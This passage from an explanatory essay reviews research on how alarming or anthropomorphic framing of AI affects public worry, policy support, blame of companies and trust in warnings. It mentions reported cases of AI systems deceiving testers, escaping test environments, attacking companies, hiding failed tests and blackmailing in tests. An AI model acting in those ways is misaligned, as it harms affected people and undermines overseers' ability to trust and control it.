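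The table shows how much the doomsday headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. "Clear" means that a result is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
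|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

As expected, the headlines strengthened beliefs about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point out of five. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three rows would show negative numbers, but only one does. In the second experiment, people who read about doomsday thought that immediate harms would matter less, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold after the correction (*p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier results, and this one did not hold up.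 A true fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely, based on a calculation from the numbers they report for the third experiment.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which the researchers describe in the text as mixed. But the evidence is against the idea that hearing about one danger distracts people from another, and some of it suggests instead that bad news about one danger makes people think worse of AI altogether. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

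This refutes a claim about public concern, at least for people who read a handful of headlines. Gilardi drew a wider lesson in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Readers can worry about both, and a rating scale lets them rate every danger highly. But an editor with one front page, or a legislative committee with time for one bill, has to choose. The experiments therefore don't test critics' fear that extinction takes up space in newspapers and parliaments. Testing that would require counting stories, hearings and laws.

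### From worry to policy

Advocates who want a law or a pause need public support as well as worry. Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, studied both in a survey experiment. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or to a control group. One article focused on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

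The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave extinction from AI the highest of seven risk ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency compared with the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the difference between the articles was not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under the study still presented this as a finding that hope creates more support for regulation.

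Roniger's explanation of the pattern fits the idea that fear needs a remedy. People who read the hopeful article thought that regulation would work better, and they found the article more believable. Readers of the frightening one found it less credible, which limited its effect on their view of the risk. But she inferred these mechanisms from emotions and opinions that people reported after reading, which nobody can randomly assign. Fear may make people easier to persuade, but people who are persuaded that AI is dangerous will also report fear. Roniger also wrote all three articles and agrees that they differ in more than emotion. She asks readers to treat the results with caution, since this was her first study of the kind and she tested "too many things without robust hypotheses". The study is useful as early work, mainly because it shows that the best message for raising alarm need not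 be the best one for every policy.

Vividness may matter as much as fear. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia short stories about dangers such as deepfakes and harmful chatbots. Stories about an individual victim increased concern more than versions that described the same problem with statistics. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It is at least as frightening as anything Sydney wrote, and it doesn't rely on giving the AI a personality.

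A larger experiment on a less frightening subject better shows how beliefs affect policy views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or nothing. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative and raised their support for regulating AI companies by 5 points. The positive text made their view 21 points more positive and lowered support for regulation by 4 points.

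The abstract reports both effects on regulation, but only the first is reasonably secure. If the positive text had no effect, a fall in support at least as large as the one the researchers found would still occur about 7% of the time, above their 5% threshold. The version they attributed to a journalist did meet that threshold, with a fall of 6 points. Even the clearer result is modest, since support for regulation moved less than a fifth as far as the belief that was supposed to drive it. An advocate who measured only beliefs would have greatly overestimated the text's effect on support for the policy.

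The two texts differed in scope too. The positive one was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one covered AI more generally. That might be why the negative text also made people gloomier about what AI would do to humanity, by about 10 points, while the positive text did not make them more hopeful.

People may also support a policy without being afraid. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (summer 2026) reported on focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. In the first round, they supported all six proposed safety measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If this is true more widely, some advocates are trying to frighten people into a position they already hold. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a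 2025 comparison of message themes, found that the extinction theme did worst.

### What people do, and for how long

Very little of this evidence is about what people did. In Roniger's experiment, both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or bring it up in conversation, though stating an intention takes little effort. Hoes and Gilardi invited some of their participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the effects on beliefs.

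People's stated intentions can also be inconsistent. Brodeur and colleagues found that reading about AI's environmental costs made people say they would use AI less in future. Yet the same people were about as willing as the control group to choose an AI-enabled thermostat, refrigerator or washing machine. When they said they would use AI less, they were perhaps expressing disapproval rather than making a plan.

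None of the effects described here, whether on belief, emotion, policy support or action, has been shown to last. The researchers measured them in the same session as the message or at the end of the same evening. Georgiadis's summary mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for her participants, their estimates would have ended up about 3 points higher instead of 7, but she did not ask them again.

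The nearest thing to evidence about longer periods is a comparison of the Observatory's two rounds. Before seeing any article or video, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3% in April 2023. These were different people, and only the second round was limited to Americans, so the rise may be partly a difference between samples. The Observatory thinks the news coverage after ChatGPT's release caused the rise. That is plausible, and months of other news may also outweigh the effect of a single article.

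### The comparison nobody has made

Several studies come near to testing villain language by itself, and each of them misses in a different way.

The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took published explanations of language models and of recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and edited each into two versions. One version included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". In the other, the quoted words were replaced with "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers surveyed American participants before and after reading, and excluded those who did badly on a reading test, which left 815.

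The wording made almost no difference. To judge this, the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

*BF* = *P*(data | the wording has an effect) ÷ *P*(data | it has none).

A Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence for an effect, and one well below 1 is evidence that there is no effect of any meaningful size. An ordinary significance test can't provide the second kind of evidence, because it can only fail to find an effect. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker, and it was inconclusive on whether the messages changed people's belief that humans might lose control of AI, the belief advocates care about most.

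This result counts against the idea that agentive wording by itself frightens people. But the experiment edited neutral explainers to say that AI thinks and decides, not that it lies, so it didn't test the effect of describing AI as having a bad character.

Hou and colleagues also gave about a hundred people a "Doomsday" packet, which included an account of Anthropic's blackmail tests and an article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears. This time, people took a much darker view of AI's effect on society after reading (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, although part of that fall may have come from changes to the questions about testing between the two surveys. The evidence on loss of control was again inconclusive. If the fall in confidence is real, it is a problem for advocates of laws requiring more tests, because readers who no longer believe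 in testing have less reason to support such laws, though they may be more willing to stop AI development altogether. Because the packet combined the blackmail tests with warnings about extinction, nobody can tell which of them changed people's views.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with a representative sample of 1,936 Americans. Some saw pictures of a Terminator robot, the logo of its master Skynet, and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film. Others saw friendly robots, everyday voice assistants or no picture. The researchers separately varied a sentence of text, which in one version warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Neither the film villains nor the warning clearly lowered support for AI by itself. Support was lowest among people who saw both, at 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with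 2.70 among those who saw voice assistants and a sentence about progress. A menacing image might therefore strengthen a menacing text, though the effect was small. The villains were also fictional, so the result may not apply to claims that a real product deceives its users.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that, in two of its studies, people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns were more likely than others to support a complete stop to AI development. In these cases, people were using the AI to deceive. Connecting AI with deception may therefore be enough to turn people against the technology, even when a person is responsible for the deception.

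The Engagious focus groups come closest to what advocates do in practice. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe, and it did not persuade conservatives. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The new script replaced the executives' warnings with this story, including the model's deception. Warnings that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to participants, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

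That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the deception mattered. The new script replaced a prediction with a real event, and that event involved an escape and a hack as well as deceit. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Telling the whole story as a security failure at OpenAI might work equally well. The AI Impacts poll weakly supports this, since arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised people's estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents did.

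The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Three groups would read different descriptions of the same incident, in which an AI system deletes a company's backups and then reports that they are intact. The first group would read that the company's software produced a false report, the second that the AI reported the backups intact, and the third that the AI lied to cover its tracks. All three would get the same account of the damage, the same estimate of how often it will happen again, and the same proposed law. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of the versions, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more than that for their third experiment.

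Keeping the danger constant is harder. A system that hides its mistakes is more dangerous than one that merely makes them, so readers could reasonably expect more harm when told that the system "lied". The researchers would therefore have to ask people how much harm they expect as well as what they want done about it. If the third group expects more harm, the word has changed what people believe about the risk, and it matters whether that belief is true. If the group expects the same harm but wants a stricter law, the difference comes from portraying the AI as a villain rather than from the facts. The researchers could also offer everyone a real petition to sign, and ask the same people again a month later.

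## Does blaming the AI take blame off the people who built it?

Nobody has isolated how the word "lied" affects people's fear of AI, but researchers have come closer to measuring how human-like descriptions affect blame. They tell people about an AI system that caused harm, vary how human the system sounds, and ask who is responsible. People often blame the system more when it sounds more human. The evidence that they blame its maker less is much weaker and depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

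### The accountability argument

Suppose a company uses a program to screen job applicants. People chose the data the program learned from, the score below which it rejects someone, and whether anybody checks the rejections. A reporter who writes that "the AI turned her down" leaves those people out. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when we say a system "decided" something than when we say a company "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations". The piece is mostly about laws and official documents, where a poorly chosen verb can make it unclear who has to test a system or answer for its mistakes.

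*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, adds that people who see an AI as a wrongdoer may demand its punishment, such as the deletion of a "rogue" chatbot, when they should be holding the humans in control accountable. That can happen, but people can demand both, as the petition to unplug Sydney showed.

Organisations sometimes deflect blame onto their software. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls that in 2020 Stanford's medical centre gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to only 7 of its about 1,300 resident physicians, and that its leaders blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but others held signs reading "We don't trust them", so the excuse did not persuade everyone.

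In January 2026, news organisations gave Elon Musk's company xAI an excuse by reporting an apology generated by its chatbot, Grok, as if it were a real statement. Users of the social network X had been getting Grok to produce sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) reports that when Reuters asked xAI for a comment, the company sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters also found a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters treated the post as a statement, and other outlets followed. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", and a subheading in The Guardian read "xAI says it is working to improve systems". But Grok had written the post because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology".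 xAI had announced nothing, and Grok had no means of investigating anything. Reuters later amended its story.

The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called this kind of framing "a gift to tech companies". It helped xAI because readers came away believing that the company had admitted a fault and started to fix it. But the episode is little evidence about the effect of describing AI as a villain, because Grok came across as sorry, and that may well be more useful to its maker than seeming wicked.

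### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether grammar alone moves blame. They gave students at the University of South Carolina a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot made by a company called Health A.I. It recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people ended up in hospital, and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about its users, and then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give good advice using the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated how responsible each party was, from 1 to 100, and how much experience they had with AI. These are the average ratings from the 122 students in the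 final sample:

| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording barely changed these averages. The company received slightly more blame in the version expected to reduce it, but the 2.8-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, so it is not evidence of a real increase.

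Petersen and Almor considered the averages uninformative because many answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100. They instead used a regression model for ordered ratings that accounted for each student's experience with AI, and they report different results. They conclude that the agent version raised blame on the AI among students with little experience (*p* = 0.032). They also report a "main effect" in which the agent version lowered blame on the company (*p* = 0.036), more strongly among experienced students.

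A main effect can point in the opposite direction from a difference in averages. If a model lets the effect of the wording depend on a person's experience, *E*, it estimates

effect of wording = *b* + *c* × *E*.

The software reports *b* as the main effect, but *b* is only the effect on people whose *E* is zero. Suppose *b* is −6 and *c* is +4. The wording lowers company blame by 6 points for a person whose *E* is 0 and raises it by 6 points for a person whose *E* is 3. If the average *E* is 2, company blame rises by 2 points on average. Reporting "a main effect of −6" would be correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that people in general blamed the company less.

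The averages therefore do not refute the model, but the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with Petersen and Almor's interpretation. *b* is negative and *c* is positive for both the AI and the company, so the effect should weaken as experience grows and eventually reverse, yet they describe the effect on the company as getting stronger. They also read the same pair of signs as more blame in one model and less blame in the other, and they do not state how they coded the two versions. If the coding was the same in both models, the simplest reading is that the agent version made inexperienced students blame both the AI and the company more, and experienced students blame both less. That would fit the averages, because most of the students had very little experience. It would also mean that the wording did not move blame from the company to the AI.

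The experiment was also small, and the researchers compared several statistical models and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make *p*-values too low. The two stories differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version says that anybody made an error. Both stories end with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which reminds readers that there is a company to blame. The result is weak evidence about agentive wording, and hardly any evidence about calling an AI a liar, because Dr. A.I. was trying to help.

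### Shares of blame and ratings of blame

Joo's experiments varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, as well as the grammar. In one, 101 people read about a video service whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. For the others, it was just an AI or an algorithm. Everyone then divided the responsibility among five parties. Those who read about Tony gave the AI 10.2% and the company 23.2%, while the others gave the AI 5.8% and the company 29.5%.

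In another experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had favoured high-status people for vaccines or censored important news. This time they rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised the blame on it from 2.4 to 3.0. Blame on the company also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, although a rise of that size could be due to chance.

The difference between these results is partly arithmetic. Suppose somebody feels 1 unit of blame towards the AI, 3 towards its programmers and 6 towards the company. The company's share is

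6 ÷ (1 + 3 + 6) = 60%.

Now a more human description raises the blame on the AI to 3 units and changes nothing else. The company's share becomes

6 ÷ (3 + 3 + 6) = 50%.

The company's share of the blame appears to fall by a sixth, though the person is just as angry with it as before. Separate ratings would show more blame for the AI and the same amount for the company.

This effect accounts for only a small part of what happened with Tony. If every other party had given up blame in proportion, the company's share would have fallen from 29.5% to about 28.1%, but it fell to 23.2%. The remaining five points might be a real shift of blame, but with only about fifty people in each group they could easily be chance. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction. The fall in company blame was barely significant on that test (*p* = 0.045) and would not have been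 on the more usual two-tailed test. Joo notes that the results depend on the measure and urges caution.

The better measure depends on what the blame is for. A court that awards damages divides a fixed total, so a share assigned to someone else can reduce what a company pays. Public opinion has no fixed total, so a voter can find an AI sinister and also want tighter rules for the firm that sells it. Advocates who hope to change laws should therefore care more about the separate ratings, which so far give them little reason to worry.

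Two other studies add little to what Joo found. Mello and colleagues had 430 people read descriptions of a home assistant that did various good and bad things. Some descriptions made it seem more human than others, and people who read those blamed the AI more. The researchers also reported "strong evidence for responsibility displacement", because people who held the AI more responsible held the company less responsible (*r* = −0.68). But this correlation could arise because some people habitually blame machines and others habitually blame companies, whatever description they read. If participants had to divide a fixed total, part of the correlation would also be arithmetic, since any two shares have a correlation of −0.5 when three parties get random shares of 100%.

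In a companion experiment with 309 people, participants also trusted a chatbot more when it used more human-like language. If both findings hold, companies have a commercial reason to make their products seem human and a legal reason not to object when people blame those products.

In the other study, Vanderbilt University's *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in humanised language or an AI described in mechanical language. The language had no significant effect on blame. People who attributed deeper human qualities to the AI did blame the platform less, but they weren't randomly assigned to hold that view, so it may not be the reason. Wording may therefore matter only if it convinces people that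 the AI has a mind, and a single human verb probably doesn't.

### An AI that acts on its own

Saying that an AI schemes or wants power implies that it acts independently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how independently an AI acted in a story where it hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user (87) more than the AI (47). When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI (74) more than the user (50).

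In another version, the AI came to want power, worked out that money would increase its influence, and decided by itself to rob the banks. Participants blamed the AI no more than before (73), and they blamed the user as much as before (49). The experiment was small, with about fifty people per version, but it suggests that once an AI has chosen to do something illegal, a sinister motive adds little to the blame.

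Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to two of the stories. In one, the company had found in testing that its AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both stories, including the one where the AI chose the crime. Adding the developer barely changed their view of the AI, but they blamed the user less. People seemed to be dividing responsibility among the humans and judging the machine separately.

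An earlier study by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found something similar. When an AI system was fully autonomous, people held its supervisor less responsible but held everyone else associated with it more responsible. This is a problem for the accountability argument that an autonomous machine will shield all the people behind it from blame.

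However, Carro and Lagnado told their participants what the developer had done wrong, which villain stories often leave out. Their experiments therefore don't rule out a simpler version of the accountability argument, in which the harm comes from omitting the developer's wrongdoing rather than from blaming the machine.

### Workers, users and victims

Blame for a mistake involving AI can fall on the people who work with it, though the accountability argument usually considers only the AI and the company. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. The stories described a two-member team that had made a mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and didn't indicate which member was at fault. People held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out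 of 100, when the other member was an AI instead of a person, even when they had to imagine being that employee. The researchers argue that an AI seems to have less freedom to act, so the human looks like the one who should have stepped in. If they are right, describing the AI as a mere tool could be unfair to a junior employee who had no real power to overrule it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens when people want to blame an AI but can't. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One juror, using the reasoning that worries Brookings, wrote that the AI deserved the most blame "because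 it deleted important business data", and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved".

The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers show how differently people did this:

| Party | First answer, all three | First juror | Second juror | Third juror |
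|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – | – |

The first juror assigned all of the AI's share of the fault to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the company's.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 shifted at least some of its share of the fault to the victim or the user. Many of these shifts can be explained by scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 answers the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, a victim with a $100,000 injury loses another $15,000 if that share rises from 10% to 25%. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

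Some of these jurors may have changed their minds on a second attempt anyway, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. The study also gives little support to the idea that human-like language leads people to blame the AI. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI in the story. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.12, and the true values could well be zero. But Nguyen and colleagues do show that telling people not to blame the machine does not make them blame its owner. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, complain that AI companies already push responsibility onto users, for example with the small print under ChatGPT that tells people to check important information.

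### When a dangerous product is worse for its maker

An advocate can reply that calling an AI dangerous accuses whoever released it. The common law has traditionally held a tiger's keeper liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was, and has treated a dog's owner in much the same way if the owner knew that the dog bit people. Calling the tiger vicious doesn't excuse its keeper. People seem to make similar moral judgements outside the law. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), people never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner.

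Comparing an AI to an employee can also increase a company's liability, because an employer is normally liable for all of an employee's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold, above which a victim can collect the full damages from one defendant. Treating the AI as a defective product can cost a company just as much. The European Union applies strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. No American state has such a rule for AI.

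But villain language can help or hurt the AI's maker, depending on whether it makes the harm sound foreseeable. The case against a dog's owner is stronger if the dog was known to bite, because the owner had been warned, and weaker if nobody could have predicted the bite. Similarly, a model with a record of deceiving its testers sounds like a known danger, while one that "went rogue" sounds like a surprise. Employers can also generally escape liability when an employee was pursuing private purposes outside the job, which is roughly what "rogue" means. Advocates who want the maker held liable should therefore stress what it knew before the release and be wary of words that make the harm sound unforeseeable.

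Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, offer another defence of blaming the machine. They agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, but they want investigators to treat the public's anger at it as a clue. If people say they don't know how a system works, the company may have explained too little. If they complain that nobody could overrule it, an institution may have given the software too much authority. If they are outraged that it did such a thing at all, designers or regulators may have failed to rule it out. This is an opinion article, not an experiment, and its proposal depends on somebody following up these clues. An institution that doesn't want to know what went wrong can ignore them and let the AI keep the blame.

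Their main example also complicates the accountability argument. Families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The families' claim that the machine decided is an accusation against the insurer, because it implies that the insurer let a program overrule doctors.

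### "The chatbot did it" in court

Courts can't accept an AI as a defendant, and *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) concludes that an injured patient's natural opponents in court are the manufacturer, the developer and the institution that used the system. A company can try to argue that the machine's independence breaks the link between the company and the harm.

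The best-known attempt to shift blame onto an AI failed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare after booking, which the airline's staff later said was not allowed. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Legal scholars who discussed the case by email in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) singled out this response. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, as Barry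 Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains.

The case doesn't prove that the defence is hopeless, though people often cite it as proof. The phrase about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's own summary of an argument that the airline never properly explained. Business Law Today puts the award at about 650 Canadian dollars and points out that the tribunal is not a court.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried this argument. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a company may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

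Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the politician behind the law, used agentive language herself. In her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she said that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". "Coaxed" presents the AI as a manipulator, but her next sentence explains how the law will make people answer for the harm. Families in two such cases also blame the chatbots for their children's deaths, and Carro and Lagnado report that the families are suing the chatbots' makers.

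Lawyers can even use a human-like chatbot's statements against the company that built it. In a copyright suit against Google, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage said its Gemini chatbot had "confirmed" that it was trained on a particular novel. Ball doubts that a model can know this about itself. One of the law firms answered that it had other evidence and looked forward to hearing Google argue that Gemini's account of itself has no legal significance.

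None of this guarantees that the right people will be held liable. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) describes cases where existing rules may leave nobody liable, or may place liability on the nearest human operator, who had little control. Most harms also never reach a court, leaving the public with only news coverage to rely on.

### Naming the system and the people

When the mock jurors could no longer blame the AI, many of them blamed somebody other than the company. This suggests that taking the AI out of a sentence is not enough to make readers consider the company. To do that, a writer has to name the company and say what it did.

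Brookings recommends that laws use technical verbs for AI, such as "classify" and "rank", and keep "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that laws name the parties involved. For example, "AI verifies identity" could become a statement that a particular contractor runs a face-matching program, which a particular developer trained on specified data. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, checks every use of "AI" in her drafts to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun.

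This works well in a statute, but in a news report technical verbs can mislead, just as calling Sydney a tool could. Air Canada did not want its chatbot to misstate the refund policy, and a reader needs to know that the system did something its owner had not intended. The same sentence can report that and the human decisions around it:

- Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved customer the wrong refund policy, and the airline, which had put the chatbot on its website, refused to honour the advice.
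- Grok produced sexualised images of girls when users asked for them, and xAI, which built it, answered a reporter's questions with "legacy media lies".
- During a hacking exercise that Anthropic was running, with an internet connection that should have been closed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and deleted some of its records.

All three describe the AI as doing something, and all three also mention the company. They leave out motives, which nobody had established. A writer who has good evidence of deception can include it and still mention the company. "The company sold an assistant that it knew would sometimes hide failed tests" is harsher than "the AI lied", and it shows readers whom to ask for an explanation.

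## Does raising the alarm cost advocates the public's trust?

Advocates can lose the public's trust even when they describe a system accurately and name the company that built it. Critics give two reasons to expect this, and they often confuse them. The first is that advocates are crying wolf, so each alarm that comes to nothing makes people less likely to believe the next one. Researchers can test this by watching what people do after false alarms. The second is that advocates engage in criti-hype, criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to advertise it. This could be true even if the public believed everything the advocates said.

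### Tornado warnings

The people who thought the 2023 petition to unplug Sydney would look like crying wolf were guessing, but meteorologists have studied the same worry for decades. The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a stated area and period, and counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there in that time. It then calculates

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings).

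For American tornado warnings the ratio is about 75%.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people, other things being equal. False alarms may have led people to disregard later warnings, but the study had no record of how people responded to warnings.

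Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. Residents of counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to have sought information, protected their property or taken shelter. If that share was entered in the statistical model in percentage points, as seems likely, a ten-point increase lowered the odds of doing any of these things by about 18%, which would reduce a 50% chance of acting to 45%.

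This result is odd, though. About 65% of the people surveyed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. A county's actual ratio also didn't predict its residents' impression of it once the researchers allowed for other factors. If false alarms work by teaching people to distrust warnings, the people who have lived through the most false alarms should notice them. Perhaps they learn to distrust warnings without being able to report it, or perhaps those counties differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues ask for "significant caution".

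A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. The ratio averaged about 87% in these counties, so few participants lived where warnings were usually right. The results are therefore better evidence that people tolerate many false alarms than that the ratio never matters.

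### Salting the roads

In a laboratory experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, students could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Most students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of a freeze reached a set threshold. The researchers controlled the rate of false alarms by varying this threshold between groups.

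Salting pays when

*p* × $5,000 > $1,000,

where *p* is the chance of a freeze, so the best threshold is 20%. At that threshold, 64% of the program's recommendations were false alarms. A warning system can be working perfectly and still be wrong most of the time, because a missed freeze costs so much more than a wasted load of salt.

The table uses the detailed results in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The last column compares how often students who received advice made the recommended choice with how often students without advice did. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

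| Program recommends salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust in the forecasts (1–6) | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

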